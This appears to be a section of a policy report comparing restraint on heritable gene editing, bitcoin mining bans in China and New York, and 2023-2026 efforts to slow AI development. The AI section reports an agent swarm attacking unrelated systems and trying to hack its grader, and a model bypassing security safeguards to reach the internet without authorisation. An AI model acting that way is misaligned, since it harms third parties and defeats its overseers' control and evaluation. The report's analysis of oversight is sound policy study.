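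In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, the nearest existing offence, and convicted two collaborators. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* adds that he was fined 3 million yuan. China then closed the gap in its law. Its 2020 Civil Code requires research on human genes and embryos to respect ethical limits. A December 2020 amendment to the Criminal Law made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

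Other countries also restricted heritable editing. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but the authorities did not approve it and he did not go ahead. His case is better evidence that restraint worked than the absence of cloned children, because a scientist with relevant skills wanted to proceed. A survey published in 2020 found that 70 of 96 countries had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it.

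### How much demand there is

A couple at risk of passing on a disease can usually have IVF, test the embryos, and choose one without the disease. This fails when every embryo will inherit it, for example when the disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and both parents have two. Ranisch (2019), in *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis*, confirms that editing would be the only way for some of these couples to have a healthy child related to both of them.

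Such couples are rare. The estimates in Undark show how much the number varies by country:

| Place | Who might need editing |
|---|---|
| United States, 19 single-gene disorders | Fewer than 12 births a year |
| India, beta thalassaemia | As many as 200 couples |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, sickle cell disease | Potentially thousands of couples |

Supporters of editing also point to couples who produce too few embryos to choose from. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* estimates that about 126 embryo-screening cycles a year in Britain yield only one viable embryo. But the chance that this embryo has the disease is one in four when each parent carries one faulty copy of a recessive gene, and one in two when one parent carries one faulty copy of a dominant gene. At those odds, 32 to 63 of the 126 cycles would leave a couple with only an affected embryo, and some of those couples could try IVF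 again.

Treating disease would therefore bring in little money in rich countries. If a company charged $100,000 for each of a dozen American births a year, it would earn $1.2 million. The potential market for enhancement is much larger. About 96,000 American babies were born through IVF in 2023. If the parents of one in ten paid $20,000 for a taller or cleverer child, sales would reach about $190 million a year.

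Some people in the industry say openly that heritable editing is for enhancement. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist and entrepreneur Max Berry showed a slide stating that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement", because screening already prevents most inherited disease. But many genes influence intelligence, each with a small effect, and experts doubt that editing could change it reliably. So far, the proven medical market has put little pressure on the restraint, and the pressure from enhancement remains speculative because nobody can yet deliver it.

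### The start-ups of 2025 and 2026

Investors began backing embryo editing in 2025. That August, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced Manhattan Project, later called Manhattan Genomics. It closed in March 2026 after the founders fell out, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin wants to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, advertises the prospect of editing genes for height and intelligence.

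The company Preventive has raised $30 million, the largest known investment in the field, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with his husband (Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s Plausible Path to the Designer Baby Business*). The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was working towards a gene-edited baby and might experiment abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. The company replied that it was doing only preclinical research (NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*).

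In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says editing embryos is unsafe and meets no compelling medical need. The organisations want to strengthen national bans and deny offenders funding, academic credit, equipment and materials. The moratorium has no legal force.

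The Alliance represents more than 400 members, including companies that develop treatments for existing patients. A disaster with an edited baby could damage public trust in those treatments, so part of the industry has a commercial reason to favour restraint. The three groups repeated their call that November, and *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made the case again in August.

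Suppliers can restrain the companies too. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base and prime editing, forbids licensees to use its CRISPR technologies to modify the human germline. Its patents give the institute leverage over any company that needs those tools, though a company working in a country where it has no patent could be harder to stop.

The technique is also improving. In June 2026 scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage. Tangermann (2026) described fears about where the work would lead in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. Reason's *New embryo editing technique takes us a step closer to designing babies* (2026) was more favourable. According to a Chemical & Engineering News headline listed by ISCT, one of the groups behind the moratorium call, base editing "fixes some mutations and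 creates others".

American law has not changed despite the investors' interest. NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* reported in 2025 that some observers expected the Trump administration to relax the rules because it favoured deregulation and IVF. But *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 the House passed a spending bill for the next fiscal year that keeps the clause.

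### A settled norm or a wait for safety

Most scientific bodies object to heritable editing only for now. The organisers of the 2023 summit in London said that researchers had not established its safety and that public debate had not finished. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved it from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". China's 2024 ethical guidelines also leave open the possibility of clinical research once scientists have resolved the risks and society broadly agrees. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who helped organise all three summits, says the technique is "definitely getting there".

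Some supporters think the wait should be short. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos* opposes very strict limits, arguing that screening can't help every couple and that editing might eventually prevent diseases caused by many genes. Supporters also cite a 2020 survey in which most people in 20 countries favoured gene editing to treat a baby's serious disease. But in 16 of those countries, most respondents also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so the survey is weak evidence of public consent.

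Others oppose heritable editing even if it becomes safe. In *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*, the Center for Genetics and Society supports a pause because it believes careful debate will lead to a permanent ban. Ben Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar's legacy, worries that parents might feel obliged to edit their children, for instance to spare them racial discrimination. He thinks society should make the choice, not individual customers, and credits the American clause with giving society time to discuss it.

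The scientists' statements call for waiting, but many of the laws are bans with no planned end. It would also be hard to tell when the scientists' condition of broad agreement had been met, since nobody has said how much agreement is enough or who would measure it. The World Health Organization published a plan for international oversight in 2021 and was supposed to review progress within three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no such review published by the end of 2025.

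Opposition to cloning is closer to a settled norm, because hardly anyone now asks to clone a child and no company is raising large sums to do it. Restraint on heritable editing is more fragile. If a company produced good safety data, Congress could end the American restriction by leaving one clause out of a budget, but China would have to amend its criminal law.

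## Bitcoin mining in China and New York

Heritable gene editing is still experimental, but bitcoin mining was already a profitable industry when China banned it in 2021 and New York State paused a small part of it in 2022. Both governments restricted the use of mining machines, but anyone could buy them, and neither government tried to stop engineers from improving them. Because an authoritarian and a democratic government acted against the same activity within two years of each other, the two cases are easier to compare than most of the cases so far.

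### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Its users share a public record of payments. Miners run computers that compete to add the next batch of entries by guessing numbers until one meets a set condition, and the winner earns new coins. The software adjusts the difficulty of this puzzle so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. A miner's income depends on its share of all guesses, and its main running cost is electricity, so miners go where power is cheap. The hashrate is the world's total guesses per second, usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where an exahash is a billion billion guesses. Anyone can estimate the hashrate from the puzzle's difficulty and how often someone solves it, but the estimate doesn't show where the machines are.

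*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains why a ban in one country tends to move mining elsewhere. When some miners switch off, the same number of coins goes to fewer machines. If 44 percent of the world's mining power shut down, each remaining machine would earn almost 80 percent more once the mining difficulty had adjusted, assuming bitcoin's price stayed the same. The extra profit leads miners to add machines until total mining power recovers.

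### China's orders of 2021

Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimate each country's share of bitcoin mining from location data collected by mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, estimated that China's share fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. This suggests the decline began well before the national ban, though the pools that supplied the data covered only about 37 percent of the network.

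Inner Mongolia, a region with a lot of coal power, moved first. In March 2021 it announced that it would close its cryptocurrency mines by the end of April to meet its energy targets. On 21 May a national committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He called on officials to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin", according to the State Council's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021). Qinghai ordered all its mines to close on 9 June, and Xinjiang's authorities closed an industrial hub at about the same time. Sichuan's planners then listed 26 suspected mines and told power companies to cut them off immediately. The mines there shut down in the early hours of 20 June, as China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reports, thirty days after the committee met.

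The committee presented mining as a financial risk. In September national planners said instead that mining used a lot of energy, emitted a lot of carbon and contributed little to the economy (Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining*, 2021). Bloomberg's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021) reports that officials blamed bitcoin miners' demand for power for a surge in illegal and dangerous coal extraction.

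Carbon emissions can't have been the whole reason, because Sichuan closed its mines during the rainy season, when they ran mostly on hydropower. Miners moved their machines there every year from coal-burning Xinjiang, and at the peak of the 2020 season Sichuan had 61 percent of China's Bitcoin computing power. The government was also tightening its control over electronic payments in 2021, which gave it a separate motive to act against a currency outside that control.

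China gave up little by banning mining. Miners worldwide were earning about 900 new bitcoins a day, worth about $35,000 each in June 2021. A 44 percent share would have brought in about $5 billion a year before costs, or roughly 0.03 percent of China's economy. The miners had far more to lose, but they had no legislature or court where they could realistically fight the ban.

### How the provinces enforced the ban

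Large mines need a lot of electricity, so officials could restrict them by controlling their power supply. In Yunnan, some miners bought power directly from generating stations to avoid the state grid's fees. Fortune (2021) noted that forcing them onto the grid would make it easier for the province to shut them down later. After the September notice, Sichuan set a surcharge of 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour for mines that had not yet closed, about three times the ordinary commercial price.

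Officials also had to find hidden mines, and Inner Mongolia set up a platform for tip-offs on 18 May. China Banking News' *Inner Mongolia Steps up Crack Down on Cryptocurrency Mining* says the platform's targets included mines disguised as data centres to get cheap land, power and tax breaks. A week later the region proposed to revoke the licences of telecoms and internet companies that mined, and to blacklist offenders, who would find it harder to travel, buy property or register a business.

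In November 2021 China's national planning agency announced further enforcement against industrial-scale mining and state-owned miners, according to Ouyang (2021), in *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*. The agency also began to consider the ban on new mines when it judged local governments' energy saving, which gave local officials a reason to stop protecting a source of revenue. In 2022 Shanghai required data centre operators to sign pledges not to mine.

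### A recorded zero and a sudden return

The Cambridge estimates for China fell to nothing within two months of the first national order, then jumped back:

| Month | China's recorded share of world mining (percent) |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46.0 |
| May 2021 | 44.0 |
| June 2021 | 34.3 |
| July 2021 | 0 |
| August 2021 | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3 |
| January 2022 | 21.1 |

Most Chinese miners did switch off. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the computing power used to mine Bitcoin worldwide fell by 38 percent in June, a figure that does not depend on knowing where miners were.

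The zero is much less believable. The pools locate miners by their internet connections, so a miner can appear to be abroad by using a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay. In August the data put more than 9 percent of world mining in Ireland and Germany combined, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) also says it is unlikely that anyone could have found or built enough hidden sites in a single month to explain September's jump. Many miners had probably carried on behind foreign relays and then grew confident enough to use local ones.

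The published figures support that explanation. They imply that world computing effort grew by about 16 EH/s between August and September, while China's recorded effort grew by 30 EH/s. Recorded effort in the rest of the world must therefore have fallen by about 14 EH/s, even though mining was very profitable. We would expect such a fall if Chinese miners had stopped pretending to be abroad.

By January 2022 China had about 40 EH/s of mining capacity, down from 71 in May 2021. The ban probably removed nearly half of the country's mining rather than all of it.

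Luxor, a mining services company, has made more recent estimates by combining pool data with machine sales and the spread of mining software. It put China's share at 14.1 percent in late 2025, the third largest in the world (Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2025). LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes the recovery to cheap electricity and a boom in data centre building in some energy-rich provinces. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put the share at 12.2 percent, or about 115 EH/s, in the third quarter of 2026. Philpot links the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, though low bitcoin prices were pushing miners in most countries to switch off their machines.

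These estimates use a different method from Cambridge's, so small differences between the two are not meaningful. But if these estimates are roughly right, China's illegal miners now make more guesses per second than its legal miners did in May 2021, because newer machines are much faster. The ban has kept China's share far below its old level but has not ended the industry.

### Where the machines went

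The United States and Kazakhstan gained the most. Between April and August 2021, the American share of world Bitcoin mining rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of machines crossing the border from China, and Kazakh mining firms overwhelmed by calls from owners who wanted space for their machines.

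Only part of the American growth came from China. American computing effort had already risen by two-thirds between January and June 2021, before many Chinese machines could have arrived. Texas and other states offered cheap power and favorable laws, so American mining would probably have kept growing without the ban, but more slowly.

Kazakhstan's mining boom was short. Power cuts in late 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners to stop temporarily, and the government raised their taxes and pursued unregistered mines. By mid-2026 the country had dropped out of the top ten bitcoin-mining countries.

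The computing power used to mine bitcoin worldwide reached its low point on 27 June 2021, had almost fully recovered by 21 December, and set a new record the following February. Bitcoin's price hit a record in November, so mining would presumably have grown during those months without the ban, which therefore held it back worldwide by some months. The ban may also have increased bitcoin's carbon footprint, according to research cited by Cambridge Judge Business School. Miners lost Sichuan's hydropower, and many of them went to Kazakhstan, which burns mostly coal. China could still count the reduction at home towards its climate targets.

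### New York's two-year moratorium

New York's legislators were worried about old power stations being used to mine bitcoin. The company Greenidge had turned a gas-fired plant on Seneca Lake into a bitcoin mine, and environmental groups feared that other owners would revive ageing plants in the same way. The state Senate passed a moratorium by 36 votes to 27 on 3 June 2022, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 22 November.

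The law was narrow. For two years, the state could not issue new air permits to power stations that burned carbon-based fuel and supplied miners directly rather than through the public grid (New York State Senate's *Moratorium on air permit issuance and renewal*). The law also restricted the renewal of existing permits. Miners who bought electricity from the grid could still open and expand. According to DeWitt (2022), Hochul stressed that she supported the industry and that mining with renewable power remained legal.

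The industry opposed even this. Perianne Boring, who ran the Digital Chamber of Commerce, a trade group, objected that legislators normally study an industry before they limit it, according to WENY's *New York to Become First State in the Nation to Limit Cryptocurrency*. The Business Council's *S.6486-D (Parker) / A.7389-C (Kelles)*, a memo from the state's main business lobby, argued that the bill would not reduce total emissions and might increase them. China's experience gives that argument some support, because miners who can't operate at one site have good reason to find another. But pausing the revival of old gas plants does not push miners towards dirtier power the way closing Sichuan's mines did.

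The moratorium was meant to allow time for a study, which the law required by November 2023. The state's environment department did not publish a draft until May 2025, six months after the moratorium expired. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025), officials identified 11 mining operations and estimated their emissions at three million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, assuming that all of them ran at full capacity. The policy options ranged from disclosure rules to outright prohibition. In October 2025 the study was still a draft, and 28 environmental groups were urging the department to finish it.

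Legislators had set the moratorium to end on a fixed date, whether or not the study was finished. A bill introduced in 2025 would have kept it in force until a year after the study was finished. Anna Kelles, one of the moratorium's original sponsors, has since proposed a tax on mining instead.

It is hard to say whether the moratorium stopped anyone from building. Bitcoin had lost about three-quarters of its value in the year before Hochul signed the law, so few investors would have wanted to convert a power station anyway.

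### How the two compare

Bitcoin mines in Sichuan lost power a month after the Chinese committee's statement. New York's governor signed the moratorium more than five months after the Senate vote, and it closed no mines. China was also restricting much more mining. New York had nearly 10 percent of American mining at the end of 2021, which works out to just under 4 percent of the world's, and the moratorium applied only to new or expanding operations of one type.

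China's ban led to widespread evasion because it left miners no legal way to continue, whereas New York miners could legally avoid the moratorium by connecting to the grid or moving to another state. Little displacement from New York was therefore likely, and none appears in the world figures. China's ban was faster and broader, so it had a much larger effect at home, but it also caused most of the hiding and nearly all of the movement abroad.

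Greenidge had legal options that Chinese miners lacked. In June 2022 the state's environmental department, citing a 2019 climate law, refused to renew the company's air permit. This decision was separate from the moratorium. Greenidge kept running while it appealed. It lost before an administrative judge in 2023 and again before the department in May 2024, then went to court. That November a judge confirmed that the department could apply the climate law to permits but overturned the refusal and sent the case back. A year later the two sides settled, and Greenidge got a five-year permit in return for cutting its emissions. *New York reverses course, grants Greenidge new air permit amid fierce backlash* (2025) reports that an electricians' union praised the deal and local campaigners condemned it.

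Chinese courts strengthened the ban. One company sued for 5.3 million yuan in lost mining income after power failures stopped its machines, but the court dismissed the claim because it considered the contract void. China's highest court published the decision as a model for other judges. After another case, Beijing judges wrote to planners in Sichuan, who had the mines in that case demolished.

Greenidge has since renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, and wants another 200 megawatts from the grid to become a data centre. In July 2026 Hochul paused permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that the state would not say whether the pause covers Vulcan's plan.

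## Calls to slow artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

The heads of several AI companies have publicly asked for limits on their own industry, whereas Bitcoin's trade groups fought New York's moratorium. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed training new models. The United States still had no law limiting how fast anyone could improve AI, and leading companies were reporting rapid progress.

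### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted developers to use the pause to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

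No leading developer announced a pause. In May Google released a new model, PaLM 2, and said it was training a successor, Gemini. In July Anthropic and Meta released new models, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. In September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This was roughly what the signatories wanted, but Altman criticised the letter in the same remarks and did not present OpenAI's plans as a response to it. By the tests used in this report, the gap in training does not count as an effect of the letter.

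Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a computer network, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for research, but a weaker one to pausing to write rules. Paul Berg's colleagues managed that at Asilomar before anyone had seen a dangerous engineered microbe.

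The same institute published a second statement in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The prohibition is a moratorium in this report's terms because it would end when those conditions were met. The conditions closely resemble those scientists set for heritable gene editing in 2015, and it would be just as hard to tell when they were met. Bengio signed again, joined by his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the largest AI companies did not sign.

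### From the July statement to the White House accord

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began to make these appeals. By late July, 1,171 AI company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published that month. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed it. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it.

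The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because competition discouraged any company or country from doing so alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

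Amodei's second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

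Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. AI companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

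According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Two days after the essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

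Trump nevertheless brought the companies together on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formalising self-regulation. The companies accepted four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but did not promise to slow down.

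Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments contain an accident, but it would not limit what either of them builds.

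### Amodei's proposals for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models. It has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and could block both releases and training.
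- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei opposed a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of its benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely. The argument about authoritarian states is a reasonable objection to a pause by one country, but a much weaker one to a joint pause that each side could verify. Verification would be hard, but it would also be hard for the speed limit that Amodei hopes to negotiate with China.

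The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

### What companies have done so far

The voluntary steps are much smaller than the proposals:

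| Measure | Done or begun by early December 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | A team from the non-profit METR works inside Anthropic | A legal duty for all frontier companies |
| Delayed training | OpenAI delayed training in September; Anthropic has moved its next model from November to January at the earliest | Legal thresholds that block training |
| Waiting before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment | 60 to 90 days, by law |
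| Holding back releases | Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models | Testers with the power to block releases |
| Cooperation with China | Steps towards an incident hotline | Shared testing and a speed limit |

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. Anthropic delayed its next model to allow time to protect it from theft and make it behave more reliably, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

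Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about half its lead. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

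Bringing in evaluators is the most important of these steps, because nobody can enforce a slowdown without knowing what companies are doing. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, says the team has six people and the company cannot veto their conclusions.

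Anthropic can, however, remove confidential information from what outside evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would undermine the purpose of pacing. But the redactions also mean that outsiders have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

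### Critics on both sides

Some critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only sensible choice is to stop. He supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would delay the loss of control by 84 days.

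By the same calculation, the legal waiting periods that Amodei proposes would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that he says would make a big difference. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, a policy supporters call SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

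Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. He objects to Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, in which a company at the frontier shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them. He argues that to lead that race, Anthropic has to keep building more capable models, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

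In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favor a company over its competitors. The charge fits the proposals only partly. They would exempt small companies far from the frontier, and the waiting period would most burden whichever company had the most capable model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic. The capability thresholds could help Anthropic more, because a challenger with weaker security might have to stop training just as it was catching up, while Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices and would have less to change.

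The charge could also be true without making the rules bad. Companies that have treatments to protect also support the moratorium on heritable gene editing, but their commercial interest does not make editing embryos any safer.

### Looking for a slowdown

The evidence from product releases is mixed. Constantin reports that Anthropic's pause on general releases has delayed some of its launches. But according to Basu, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent on the day of the White House accord.

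AI capabilities kept rising. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind attributed a large advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up the company's research enough to meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Spending is harder to judge, because companies will not report figures for the last three months of 2026 until the new year. They were still raising huge sums. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a value of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's draft prospectus described how the company could reach a value of more than $2 trillion. But Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

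None of this proves that the September appeal failed. Developers had probably at least begun training most of the autumn's models before Amodei published his first essay. A training delay that starts in November would not affect releases until some months into 2027. So far, two companies have delayed particular models, but there is no sign that the industry as a whole has slowed.

### Why companies find it hard to slow down alone

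Game theorists would describe the companies' problem with a table like the one below, in which two companies each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers are invented and show how much each company values the result, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Company B paces | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

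If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had paced.

A penalty can change this. Suppose that both companies have agreed to pace, inspectors catch a breach with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. Racing is then worth 4 − *pF* against a rival that paces and 2 − *pF* against one that races. Pacing is better in both cases if *pF* is more than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than half of the breaches. Embedded evaluators raise *p* but don't change *F*, and under a voluntary accord the only penalty is damage to a company's reputation.

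The numbers might be wrong. If racing could cause a disaster that also ruined the company responsible, racing against a rival that paces might be worth 2.5 rather than 4. Each company would then prefer to pace as long as it was sure the other would too, and evaluators alone might be enough. The executives talk as if this were their situation. But companies would have good reason to say the same thing if the value were 4, so their statements are weak evidence. Anthropic's choice of a 14-day wait for itself, and 60 to 90 days for everyone, is what we would expect in either case.

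American competition law may also hinder a joint slowdown, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a pact to improve AI more slowly could look like one. Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. Both can be right, since a company can delay its own model without permission, but agreeing on a schedule with rivals is legally riskier.

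### Warning time in an agreement with China

The two governments face the same problem as the two companies, but no court can penalize them. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves harder still.

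A speed limit would be safe only if each side had time to respond when the other broke it. That warning time depends on computing power, or compute. If a forbidden model takes a fixed number of calculations to train, the number of days a country needs to train it is that total divided by the calculations its chips can do in a day. In the invented example below, the country's daily capacity triples each year. The last row also assumes better training methods that halve the calculations needed.

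| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations the chips can do per day | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Days to train a model that needs 1,200 | 120 | 40 | 13 |
| Days if the number needed also halves each year | 120 | 20 | 3 |

In this example, the warning time shrinks from four months to less than two weeks, or to a few days with better methods, without anyone breaking the agreement. Governments could not rely on a treaty that limited only training and let both sides keep adding chips.

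The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with a similar problem by limiting centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran had to put most of them into storage, and American officials estimated that this lengthened the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. An equivalent agreement on AI would have to count chips or data centres, and it would be easier to reach while there were fewer of them.

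The real warning time would be somewhat longer than the time in the table. A country would also need time to gather its chips into one project, and large data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Delay could also weaken a government's power over companies in its own country. In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to control.

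The American government is already becoming more dependent on AI. On the day of the White House accord, Trump opened an AI-powered website for federal services. Companies worth more than a trillion dollars can spend heavily on lobbying, and many voters' savings may soon depend on those companies' share prices. Officials also cannot regulate a speed-up in research if it is kept secret from them.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, control over the model is permanently lost, because anyone can copy the weights and no government can recall the copies.

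Governments can still restrain a large industry. Germany made utilities close profitable reactors, and Sichuan cut off its bitcoin mines within a month. AI companies need even larger sites and far more specialised chips than bitcoin miners do, and they will remain easy to find as long as the best models require such sites and chips.

### Chip export controls and limits on data centres

The United States has used this dependence on chips to slow China. In October 2022 it barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, along with much of the equipment for making them. The aim was to slow a rival rather than American AI development, though Nvidia lost sales. The company designed weaker chips to fit under the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 Trump partly reversed the policy, saying Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved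 Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25 percent cut.

Four years after the first controls, China is still close behind. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, according to Parekh.

The controls' contribution to that lead is hard to estimate because nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have advanced with all the chips they wanted. The controls also gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which could make them less effective over time.

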